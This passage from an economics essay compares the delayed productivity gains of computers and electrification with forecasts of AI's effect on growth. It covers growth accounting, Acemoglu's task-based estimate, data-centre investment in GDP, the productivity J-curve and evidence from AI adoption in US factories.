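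Output per hour in the United States grew 1.5% a year in 1973–97, faster in 1997–2005, and 1.4% a year in 2005–18. The growth rate showed no lasting change, although a comparison of only the first two periods would suggest that computers had transformed the economy. The fast years did leave the level of output per hour permanently higher, but fast growth in the computer age lasted only about ten years, compared with a quarter of a century before 1973.

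### Why computers did not cause the slowdown

The slowdown began in 1973, before the first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977. IBM's followed in 1981, when the worst of the slowdown was nearly over. Triplett also notes that most industrialized members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, had similar slowdowns. The puzzle was that computers did not reverse a slowdown already under way.

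The causes of the slowdown remain uncertain. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.9 percentage points between 1960–73 and 1973–81, and in the BLS table the whole fall was in TFP. Capital deepening contributed slightly more in the second period, and labour composition contributed the same, so a lack of investment or a less experienced workforce can't explain the fall, at least as the BLS measures them.

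Many economists blamed the slowdown on oil. Arab producers imposed an embargo in 1973, the year growth slowed, and expensive energy hurt many countries at once. Higher prices could also have made machines that used a lot of energy less useful, even though they still counted as capital. But oil prices collapsed in 1986 and productivity growth did not return to its earlier rate for another decade, so while oil may help explain why the slowdown began, it does not explain why it lasted so long.

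Another proposed cause is the shift of workers from factories and farms to services, where productivity often grows slowly. This probably held growth back, but it was too gradual to explain a sudden slowdown. Triplett notes that more than half of American workers already worked outside the traditional goods-producing industries in 1940.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued that the economy had used up most of the gains from the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. His argument fits the fall in TFP growth and how long it lasted, but it is hard to test because TFP growth is only a remainder. Sprague compares this remainder to dark matter, whose influence cosmologists can measure without knowing what it is made of.

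Others suspected that the statistics had missed real growth. This could explain the slowdown only if the errors grew after 1973, since a constant error would lower measured growth equally before and after.

None of these explanations has won general agreement. Triplett wrote in 1998 that the slowdown had "resisted all attempts at solution", and the Congressional Research Service (2004) still called it "poorly understood". This matters for the comparison with AI because, if economists don't know what held growth down after 1973, they can't say how large an effect computers would have needed to offset it.

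### The revival and the industries behind it

The revival began around 1995, but few people noticed at first. Labour productivity grew by 2.1% in 1996 and 1.9% in 1997, roughly its long-run average, then by 3.1% in 1998 and 3.8% in 1999. Economists needed several years of data to distinguish a lasting change from a good year or two.

Economists were also slow to credit computers. According to Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), early studies found that information technology mattered little, and economists recognized its importance only after the investment boom of the late 1990s. Jorgenson and colleagues were then too optimistic, projecting that private-sector productivity would grow by about 2.5% a year over the next decade. Productivity in nonfarm business grew by only about 1.4% a year from 2007 to 2016.

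TFP growth was 1.0 percentage point higher in 1997–2005 than in 1981–97, and the contribution of capital deepening was 0.6 points higher. In growth accounting, information technology explains a large part of both increases. Companies that made computers and chips had become much more productive, and companies in other industries were buying more of their products.

*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* found that industries producing information technology generated less than 5% of national income but contributed nearly half of the increase in productivity growth after 1995.

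Economists disagreed about the rest. Kevin Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002) compared industries by how intensively they used information technology. Productivity growth had risen in most industries, and more in the heavy users. Industries that made the technology or used it intensively accounted for nearly all of the national increase, while the others made no net contribution.

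The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, described a narrower revival in *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (2001). Six industries accounted for almost all of the net increase: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. McKinsey also gave technology less credit. In retail, it emphasized competition from Wal-Mart, whose methods of running large stores and managing supplies forced rivals to improve.

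The word "net" explains much of the apparent conflict over how widespread the revival was. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size. Productivity growth rises by five percentage points in two of them and by one point in five others, and it falls by a combined five points in the remaining three. The national rate rises by one point:

(2 × 5 + 5 × 1 − 5) ÷ 10 = 1

Growth rose in seven industries out of ten, but the top two account for the whole net increase because the changes in the others cancel out. How widespread the revival appears therefore depends on whether we count industries or add up their contributions.

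### Gordon's objection

Gordon thought even this evidence overstated the revival. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he estimated that productivity growth had risen by about 1.3 percentage points between 1972–95 and 1995–99. He attributed about 0.5 points of this to the business cycle, because firms in a boom get more work out of their existing staff before they hire. That left a rise of about 0.8 points in the underlying trend.

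He then traced all of that 0.8 to manufacturers of durable goods, including computers. He found no revival in the other 88% of the private economy. Firms there had invested heavily in computers, and once he subtracted the effect of that investment, their TFP growth had slowed. If Gordon was right, computer makers had become far more productive, but the firms that bought computers had gained little.

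Economists could test his argument against the next few years. A boom-time gain should disappear in a recession, but labour productivity grew by 2.7% in the recession year of 2001 and by 4.3% in 2002. Growth was also faster in 2000–05, at 3.0% a year, than in 1995–2000, at 2.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Jorgenson and colleagues found that information technology became less important as a source of growth after the dot-com crash of 2000. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the revival came only from a boom and from more efficient computer manufacturing.

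Other evidence supports Gordon. The National Academies report that the computer and electronics industry produced almost all of manufacturing's TFP growth from 1987 to 2019. His broader doubt that computers would match the great inventions also looks justified, since fast growth lasted only about a decade.

The revival was also largely confined to the United States. Sprague notes that other advanced economies had no similar speed-up, although their firms could buy the same computers. Access to the technology was evidently not enough to raise national growth.

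### The executives' forecasts beside the revival

The revival raised US growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to add 0.5 points a year, about a third as much, and the Americans among them expect 0.75 points, half as much as the revival.

The forecast for firms that use AI is more ambitious than this suggests, because the revival included large gains at computer makers, while the survey mostly asks firms about AI that they use. If nearly half of the 1.5 points came from the makers of information technology, the rest of the economy contributed about 0.8 points, which is roughly what American executives expect AI to add at their own firms. The comparison is rough because the executives were judging sales per employee, not output per hour.

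The forecasts also cover only AI's contribution, while the 1.5 points is a change in growth from all causes. National growth would rise by the full 0.75 points only if nothing else changed and AI had contributed nothing before. American executives already credit AI with almost 0.1 point a year, so they are forecasting an increase of about 0.65 points.

US labour productivity grew 1.5% a year in 2007–19. A gain of 0.75 points would raise that to about 2.25%, slightly above the average since 1947 but well below the 3% of the revival. Output per hour would then double in 31 years instead of 47. Growth has already averaged 2.2% since 2019, for reasons economists dispute, so 1.5% may no longer be the right starting point.

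The revival lasted about ten years, and by 2005 it had left output per hour about 16% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. The executives' forecasts cover only three years, over which American executives expect a total gain of 2.25%. That would be hard to pick out in national data because growth varies so much from year to year. Labour productivity grew by 3.4% in 2010 and not at all in 2011.

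## A technology too small to move the total

One early explanation for the paradox was that firms had too few computers to raise growth much, even though Solow assumed computers were everywhere. They sat on millions of desks in the 1980s, but they were a tiny part of the machines, buildings and other capital that firms used. Even if each computer was very productive, together they could add only a little to national output. Some of the lowest forecasts for AI rest on the same reasoning.

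### An input's share times its growth

Economists test this idea with growth accounting, a method that Solow himself pioneered in 1957. It works like the TFP calculation for the furniture workshop, but with computers as a separate input:

output growth = (computers' share × growth of computers) + (other capital's share × growth of other capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + TFP growth

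An input's contribution to output growth is its share of total income times its growth rate. Suppose that computers earn 1% of income and that the stock of computers grows by 20% a year:

0.01 × 20% = 0.2 percentage points a year

The stock of computers would have to double every year to contribute one percentage point to output growth. Labour, with a share of perhaps 70%, contributes 0.7 points when hours worked grow by 1%.

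Income shares are the right weights only if firms buy each kind of capital until an extra dollar earns the same net return in each. If an extra dollar earned a higher net return in computers than in lorries, firms would buy more computers and fewer lorries until the returns were equal.

To match the net return on other investments, computers still need a much higher gross return, because they lose value so quickly. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, the Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculated the gross return needed on a personal computer in 1997. Its owner needed a net return of about 4%, plus 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover the yearly fall in computer prices, so each $1,000 of computers had to bring in $680 a year.

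For this reason, computers account for a larger share of income than their market value would suggest. Jorgenson and Stiroh found in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000) that information technology made up 3.4% of tangible capital in 1998 but supplied 11.2% of the services from that capital.

### Computers before and after 1995

Oliner and Sichel had applied the method six years earlier in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), when many observers doubted that companies were getting their money's worth from computers. According to Triplett, they found that computers made up about 2% of the capital stock and contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

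They then checked whether other assumptions would produce a bigger number. They widened the definition to include all information-processing equipment, and then software and the workers who used computers, but the contribution stayed small. They also assumed that computers earned much higher returns than other capital, as several economists had argued, and still got only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

The slowdown after 1973 had cut labour productivity growth by about 1.4 percentage points a year, so computers could not have offset it under any of these assumptions. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel wrote that there had been no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

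Computers' small share explains why they did little for output and labour productivity, but Triplett points out that TFP is a separate term in the equation. Buying more machines need not raise TFP, as in the furniture workshop. The lack of a visible effect on TFP is therefore a puzzle only for people who expected computers to bring benefits beyond the return their owners earned.

Computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year in 1995–98, compared with 15% in the early 1990s, and firms bought far more computing power. The table gives Oliner and Sichel's figures for computer hardware.

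| Computer hardware, yearly averages | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of the stock | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution to output growth (percentage points) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The contributions differ slightly from share times growth because Oliner and Sichel calculated them year by year. Hardware's share of income was still less than 2% in the late 1990s, and its contribution rose mainly because the stock was growing twice as fast. A small input can therefore matter, but only while it keeps growing that fast.

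Oliner and Sichel estimated that labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–99. They attributed 0.46 points of this to firms' use of information technology, including software and communications equipment, and 0.26 points to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together these account for about two-thirds of the increase.

The contribution from producing a technology also depends on the producers' share of output multiplied by their productivity growth. Chip makers accounted for only 0.9% of business output, but their TFP grew by 45% a year, which added about 0.4 percentage points to national TFP growth.

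Jorgenson and Stiroh found a similar acceleration, from 1.4% a year in 1990–95 to 2.4% in 1995–98. In their estimates, business information technology's contribution to output growth rose from 0.40 to 0.76 points, and its producers' contribution to TFP growth rose from 0.25 to 0.44. The two increases add up to 0.55 points, roughly half of the acceleration. Their figure is lower partly because they counted the services of homes and household goods as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total.

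Whelan (2000), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, credited computers with all the acceleration. He argued that the usual statistics understated the stock of working computers because they treated an old machine's loss of market value as a loss of capacity. Firms often retire computers that still work because better ones are available.

These economists agreed that computers mattered much more after 1995, but that doesn't mean computers transformed the firms that bought them. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that users benefited beyond the normal return on their investment. Finance and other service industries had invested heavily in computers, yet their productivity still grew slowly.

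Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, even estimated a negative contribution from 1974 to 1998, because he also counted the disruption that new computers cause. Oliner and Sichel thought he had overstated this temporary disruption, since computers need constant support long after firms install them.

### Acemoglu's calculation for AI

Oliner and Sichel also roughly estimated how much online commerce, then getting a great deal of attention, had added to growth. On a generous count, online sales, including those between businesses, came to about $135 billion in 1999. If selling online saved 10% of the cost, the total saving was $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

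Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the same reasoning to AI, using tasks instead of sales. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which states that when one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, national productivity rises by roughly that part's share of the economy times the saving. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) writes this as four factors multiplied together.

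| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US job tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% of tasks |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of tasks |
| Average saving in labour cost on those tasks | 27% | 1.24% of labour costs |
| Labour's share of total costs | about 53% | 0.66% of total costs |

The first three values appear in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an article about Acemoglu's work. The fourth is the labour share that reproduces the result in the abstract of his paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a rise in TFP of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

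The 0.5% that *Fortune* quoted is Acemoglu's lower estimate. He thinks his higher estimate, 0.66%, may be too high because he expects later gains to come from harder tasks than those in the early studies. The 0.5% is the total gain in TFP, not output per hour, over a decade, or about 0.05% a year. The executives' forecast in *Firm Data on AI* is also about 0.5%, but for each year, so it is about ten times as large.

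Two of the inputs look weak. The 23% comes from a study of how many visual tasks firms could profitably automate with computer vision. Acemoglu applied it to all exposed tasks. But a firm may need to buy cameras and train a special model to inspect its products, whereas it can rent a language model by the month. The 27% comes from early studies of particular tasks, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

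*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but its method leaves out the most important channels. Research may be one of them. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, which could produce inventions that don't count as savings on existing tasks. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what firms gain by doing today's work more cheaply.

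### Why other forecasts are so much higher

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years after widespread adoption. Over the decade, that would add 16% to output per hour, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% for total factor productivity.

Part of the gap comes from the different measures. When TFP rises, new investment becomes more profitable, and the extra capital raises output per hour further. In standard growth theory, the eventual gain in output per hour is the gain in TFP divided by labour's share:

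0.66% ÷ 0.53 = 1.25%

This fits the 1.1% to 1.6% range MIT reports for AI's effect on GDP over ten years. The Goldman Sachs estimate, measured the same way, is about 13 times as large as Acemoglu's.

The number of exposed tasks explains little of the difference. Goldman Sachs put it at about a quarter of US work, only slightly above Acemoglu's 20%. To gain 16% from a quarter of all work, firms would have to use AI for every one of those tasks and save 64% of the labour cost:

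0.25 × 1.00 × 0.64 = 16%

Goldman Sachs did not use this formula, but putting its estimate in these terms shows where the two forecasts differ. Raising the share of exposed tasks that firms automate from 23% to 100% makes the gain 4.3 times as large. Raising the saving from 27% to 64% makes it 2.4 times as large, and the wider exposure makes it only 1.25 times as large. The forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much of the work AI could do is automated within ten years.

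Later estimates still vary widely. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 forecast of 0.1 point a year for TFP is at the bottom of that range. American executives expect AI to raise their firms' sales per employee by 2.25% over three years, which is more than Acemoglu's calculation implies for output per hour over ten years.

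Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are much more optimistic, although they argue against even higher forecasts. They consider it extremely unlikely that GDP will grow by more than 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least double the current rate of about 2%. They list several conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth, the first of which is fast automation across the whole economy.

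Another of their conditions is that people keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheaper. If they don't, a small share can limit growth even if AI becomes extremely capable. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all costs and AI does it for free. The economy can then produce about 2% more with the same resources, but bookkeeping's share of spending falls to zero, so further improvements in automated bookkeeping add nothing. Growth then depends on the remaining 98%, including work that AI can't do or that customers want a person to do.

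### Data centres and imported chips in GDP

Investment in AI is large. According to Sytsma, AI-related investment accounted for more of US GDP growth in 2025 than consumer spending did. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and some other goods. These increases, together with higher software prices, were enough to affect overall inflation.

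Much of the spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone uses the technology. GDP includes investment, so a data centre counts towards it during construction. But investment also includes equipment made abroad, which statisticians remove by subtracting imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, the project directly adds $4 billion to GDP.

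| Item in the national accounts | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Investment in the building and its equipment | +$10 billion |
| Imported chips and servers | −$6 billion |
| Total | +$4 billion |

Subtracting imports removes the $6 billion that was counted in investment and leaves the $4 billion of work done in the country, so the imports do not make the United States poorer.

That $4 billion need not raise productivity either, because construction workers and electricians work extra hours to produce it. If they produce as much per hour as the average worker, output per hour stays the same. A construction boom can therefore raise GDP growth while the firms that will use the data centre work as before.

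Imports also weaken one of the ways computers raised growth in the 1990s. US TFP rose directly then as American factories became better at making chips. When a foreign factory improves, the gain appears in its own country's TFP, and American firms benefit only by buying cheaper or better equipment.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI investment, so it is hard to measure exactly how much it has added to GDP. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated the contribution for the Federal Reserve by combining investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade in computer equipment. They found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied considerably between quarters. When imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment.

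Their estimate also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers and electrical equipment for factories. Company accounts also combine AI with other spending. Amazon is consistently the biggest investor among the large technology companies, but only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking equipment. Much of the rest serves its delivery business.

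### Whether AI is small in the same sense

AI equipment may already be too large for the explanation that Oliner and Sichel gave for computers in 1994. If AI chips and servers earned 1% of national income and their stock grew by 60% a year, they would contribute 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, about as much as computer hardware did in the late 1990s. These numbers are illustrative, but a 1% share does not require an enormous stock, because AI chips, like the personal computers of 1997, must earn a high gross return before they become obsolete.

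National data are consistent with a large effect from investment. Sytsma calculates that capital deepening contributed about 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 2023, up from 0.3 in 2010–19, while TFP growth improved only modestly. But his figures cover all capital, and he does not claim that AI caused the increase.

Growth accounting may also overstate how much AI investment adds to output. The method assumes that firms own about as much of each kind of capital as they can profitably use. But companies are building data centres partly for demand they expect later, so some of the equipment may earn less than a normal return at first. Overstating its contribution would make TFP growth look lower than it is.

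Firms bought computers and counted them as their own capital, but most rent AI from companies that own the data centres. They therefore record AI as a purchased service, like legal advice or electricity. Soto and colleagues note that this may spread AI's contribution across the industries that use it and make it hard to identify. A law firm that works faster with AI may produce more per hour, but no entry in its accounts shows how much of the gain came from AI.

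For these firms, the relevant share is the share of work that involves AI. Executives use it for only about 1.5 hours a week, while the American employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported 1.8 hours, or 5% of a 36-hour week. That is already slightly more than the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected firms to automate within ten years. The comparison is rough, because hours and tasks are different measures and people may use AI for an hour without automating anything, but by it his adoption figure looks low.

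If AI saved these employees 27% of the labour cost on 5% of their work, it would already have raised their output per hour by about 1.35%. The employees estimated a gain of only 0.49% over three years. AI may save less time in ordinary work than it did in the early studies, or firms may not be turning the time saved into more output.

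## Delay while firms reorganise

A clerk who drafts letters in half the time adds little to a law firm's output if each letter still waits two days for a partner's signature. To benefit, the firm has to change who may sign letters or take on more cases. Many economists think that firms gain much from new technologies in general only after making complementary changes, such as new layouts, jobs, skills and rules. Those changes take years, which would explain why the gains from computers came late and why the gains from AI have hardly begun.

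Paul David's short 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* gave this argument its best-known example. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post written just after his death, recounts it. Two decades after the light bulb was invented in 1879, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

### One large motor, then many small ones

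Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from the reports of engineers of the time. A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Managers had to line machines in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.

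The first factories to use electric power kept nearly all of this equipment. Their owners replaced the steam engine with one or two large motors and connected these to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The change could not save much, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. Even the better systems that followed typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. At best, the saving was:

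0.25 × 3% = 0.75% of total cost

In the next stage, which engineers called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, and managers could shut down one workshop without stopping the others.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Cranes could move through the space the shafts had occupied, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried the shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Firms pleased with their motors were probably the most eager to report, but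 even a quarter of that gain would far exceed the saving on fuel.

Unit drive also cost more to install. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. An owner who looked only at the power bill would have seen little reason to pay for unit drive.

The table combines figures from Devine and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). The two productivity rows are indexes for US manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100.

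| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of factory power | under 5% | 25% | just over 50% | nearly 80% |
| Output per hour worked | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

The share of factory power supplied by electric motors rose from almost nothing to half by 1919, while output per hour rose by only 12% to 14% a decade. Output per hour then rose by 72% in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year in that decade.

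David and Wright argue that the delay occurred mainly because the old factories still worked. Replacing a serviceable building designed around shafts was not profitable, so owners added motors to what they had. Regional utilities also began supplying cheap power only after about 1914. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive.

Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. That cause may have been electricity, but labour had also become more expensive. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave managers a strong reason to use labour better. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading at the time.

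David and Wright attribute the productivity gains to both electrification and more expensive labour. They found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more, so electricity probably mattered. We can't tell from this history how long firms would have kept their old layouts if labour had stayed cheap.

### Computers and the organisation of work

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for a similar pattern among large American firms in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They tested whether computers, new products, and a reorganisation of work that gave more decisions to teams and individual workers were complements, meaning that firms gain more from combining them than from the sum of each alone. They found that firms tended to adopt these changes together and to employ more skilled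 workers when they did, and that computers contributed more to output in firms that had reorganised.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for the paradox. The numbers are output per worker, starting from 100.

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 100 | 101 |
| New computers | 101 | 108 |

Buying computers or reorganising adds 1% alone, but doing both adds 8%. If nine firms in ten buy computers and keep their old organisation, the average gain is less than 2%, and most managers will truthfully report that computers have done little for them. National growth then depends more on how quickly firms reorganise than on how many computers they buy.

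The study is weaker evidence about timing, because Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured each firm's organisation only once, in the mid-1990s, and so could not follow firms as they reorganised. Well-managed firms may also be better at both buying computers and organising work, so part of the apparent benefit of combining the two may come from good management.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. A firm that pays its staff to redesign its processes is investing, since it gives up output now to produce more later. Statisticians would record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but they record most redesign and training only as a cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this omission affects measured productivity. While firms are building this intangible capital, part of their output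 is missing from the figures, so productivity growth looks too low. Later, when the capital is helping to produce recorded output, one of the inputs is missing, so growth looks too high.

A hypothetical firm has the same staff and machines throughout, valued at 100 units a year. In years 2 and 3, it uses a tenth of them to redesign its processes. Each 10 units of redesign raise output by 2 units a year, starting the following year, and the new processes don't wear out.

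| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 92 | 104 | 104 |
| Unrecorded output: new processes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Full output** | 100 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 104 |
| Recorded input: staff and machines | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrecorded input: earlier redesign | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Full input** | 100 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 104 |
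| Recorded TFP | 100 | 90 | 92 | 104 | 104 |
| Full TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Recorded TFP falls by 10% in year 2 and jumps by 13% in year 4. On a chart, it would form a rough J, dipping below its starting point and then rising above it. Full TFP never changes, because the firm earned exactly the return it had paid for. Each worker really does end up producing 4% more. But an economist who saw only the recorded figures would first suspect that the redesign had failed, and later credit the firm with sudden technical progress that required no investment.

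For a whole economy, the error depends on growth rates:

error in TFP growth ≈ (income share of unrecorded capital × its growth) − (output share of unrecorded investment × its growth)

Suppose both shares are 4%, the stock of unrecorded capital grows by 10% a year, and firms increase their unrecorded investment by 30% a year. Measured TFP growth is then too low by about 0.8 percentage points (0.4 − 1.2). If the investment also grew by 10%, there would be no error, however large the investment was. High spending on reorganising for AI therefore shows that growth is understated only if that spending is also rising quickly.

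Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if it counted the intangible capital that went with computer hardware and software. Spread evenly over the 30 years after Solow's remark, that gap would come to about 0.5 percentage points of growth a year, roughly a third of the fall in TFP growth after 1973. The yearly figure would be smaller if part of the gap had opened earlier. The gap remained in 2017, long after the revival, so overstated growth in the later years had not yet cancelled out the earlier unrecorded growth.

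The estimate uses share prices because nobody records intangible capital directly. If investors value a firm that owns $1 million of computers at much more than an otherwise similar firm without them, economists treat the excess as the value of the processes and skills that go with the computers. But investors also pay more for a firm that can overcharge its customers, and they are sometimes too optimistic. This makes the method risky for AI in 2026, when high share prices partly reflect investors' belief in the gains that economists are trying to detect.

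### AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a compulsory US Census Bureau survey of factories covering 2021. The researchers helped the Bureau write the survey's questions about AI, then linked the answers to data on each plant's output, workforce, equipment and management. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that practically none had used AI in 2012.

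*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI, mostly for a small part of their work. This AI predated ChatGPT and included cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail.

At first sight, plants that used more AI were more productive. Bigger and better-equipped plants use more AI, however, and McElheran and colleagues found that the relationship turned negative once they compared plants of similar size, industry, management and equipment. A plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had 1.33% lower TFP. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely plants differ from the average.)

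McElheran and colleagues' second estimate is a productivity loss of about 44%. They compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The plants that didn't report this obstacle used about 8% more AI. If the difference in expertise affects productivity only through AI, then any productivity gap between the two groups is due to AI. They apply the 44% only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, not to experienced users.

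The number may be unreliable even for those plants. The two groups differ so little in their use of AI that the method has to multiply the productivity gap many times over, which also magnifies any other difference between the groups. The 1.33% is a safer guide to the size of the initial loss.

The same firms did better later. Among younger plants, using one standard deviation more AI was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Firms of all ages that used more AI added 0.8% to their workforce over four years while the sector shrank by 1.5%. These figures cover only surviving firms, so they leave out any that adopted AI and failed. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

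They attribute the dip to real disruption more than to unrecorded investment. McElheran told MIT Sloan, in *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, that "AI isn't plug-and-play". Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. At older plants, about half of the loss in TFP was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production problems. Younger plants have fewer such routines to lose.

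Brynjolfsson co-wrote this study, the J-curve paper and the 2002 study of computers, so the three are less independent than they look. The executive survey also fits the factory results poorly. If adopting AI commonly caused a dip, many executives should have reported lower sales per employee, yet those who noticed any effect mostly reported gains. Perhaps a chatbot disrupts an office less than a new inspection system disrupts a production line. If so, firms may avoid the dip, but the factory results would be weaker evidence that a later rise is coming.

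### What would count against the argument

Supporters of the delay explanation can credit reorganisation if productivity rises and say that firms need more time if it doesn't. To make the claim testable, they have to say when the gains should arrive and what evidence should appear before then.

If firms are already reorganising on a large scale, they are building assets that the accounts omit, and productivity is higher than it looks. If they have hardly started, the accounts are missing little output and the gains are further off. The second case seems closer to the truth in 2026. Executives use AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and Gao reports that the risk consultancy Marsh surveyed more than 4,500 personnel and risk specialists and concluded that most firms treat AI as an attachment to existing jobs and processes. This closely resembles bolting a motor to the old shafts. Marsh's sister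 company Mercer sells advice on redesigning jobs, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but executives' light use of AI also supports it.

Several observations would count against a delayed payoff:

- Firms that redesigned their work around AI several years ago do no better than similar firms that merely bought it.
- The advantage of AI users over similar non-users does not grow with the time since they adopted it.
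- Firms drop AI projects after reorganising for them, and new firms built around AI do no better than old ones.
- Spending on training and redesign stops growing, but measured productivity still fails to rise.

A quick, broad rise in productivity at firms that had changed only their software would also be evidence against the argument, since it would show that reorganisation was unnecessary. Researchers can't test the argument with national figures alone. They need to follow the same firms over time and record when each one adopted AI and how it changed its work.

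In his February note for Apollo, Slok allowed that AI might not follow a J-curve ("Maybe not," he wrote), since waiting does not guarantee that firms will create enough value with it.

Some technologies never delivered the gains expected of them. David recalls the promise that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants went on to supply a great deal of electricity, but never at that price. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and airlines then went back to slower aircraft. In the early years, a supporter of either technology could have said that the gains were merely late, and the lack of gains alone could not have proved them wrong.

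People who cite steam, electricity and computers as precedents for AI are choosing only successful technologies. Economists usually call something a general-purpose technology after it has transformed the economy, so we should expect technologies with that label to have succeeded eventually. A fairer test would count how many of all the inventions that looked transformative in their first few years went on to succeed.

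Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, partly avoid this problem by looking for the features of a general-purpose technology while AI is still new. They conclude that generative AI has these features and also makes research more efficient. They contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity while workplaces were installing it and then added nothing more to growth. Growth can therefore return to its old rate even after long-delayed gains arrive. Baily and colleagues are hopeful about the size of AI's gains but not their speed, because firms have historically been slow to absorb general-purpose technologies.

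### How long AI's delay might last

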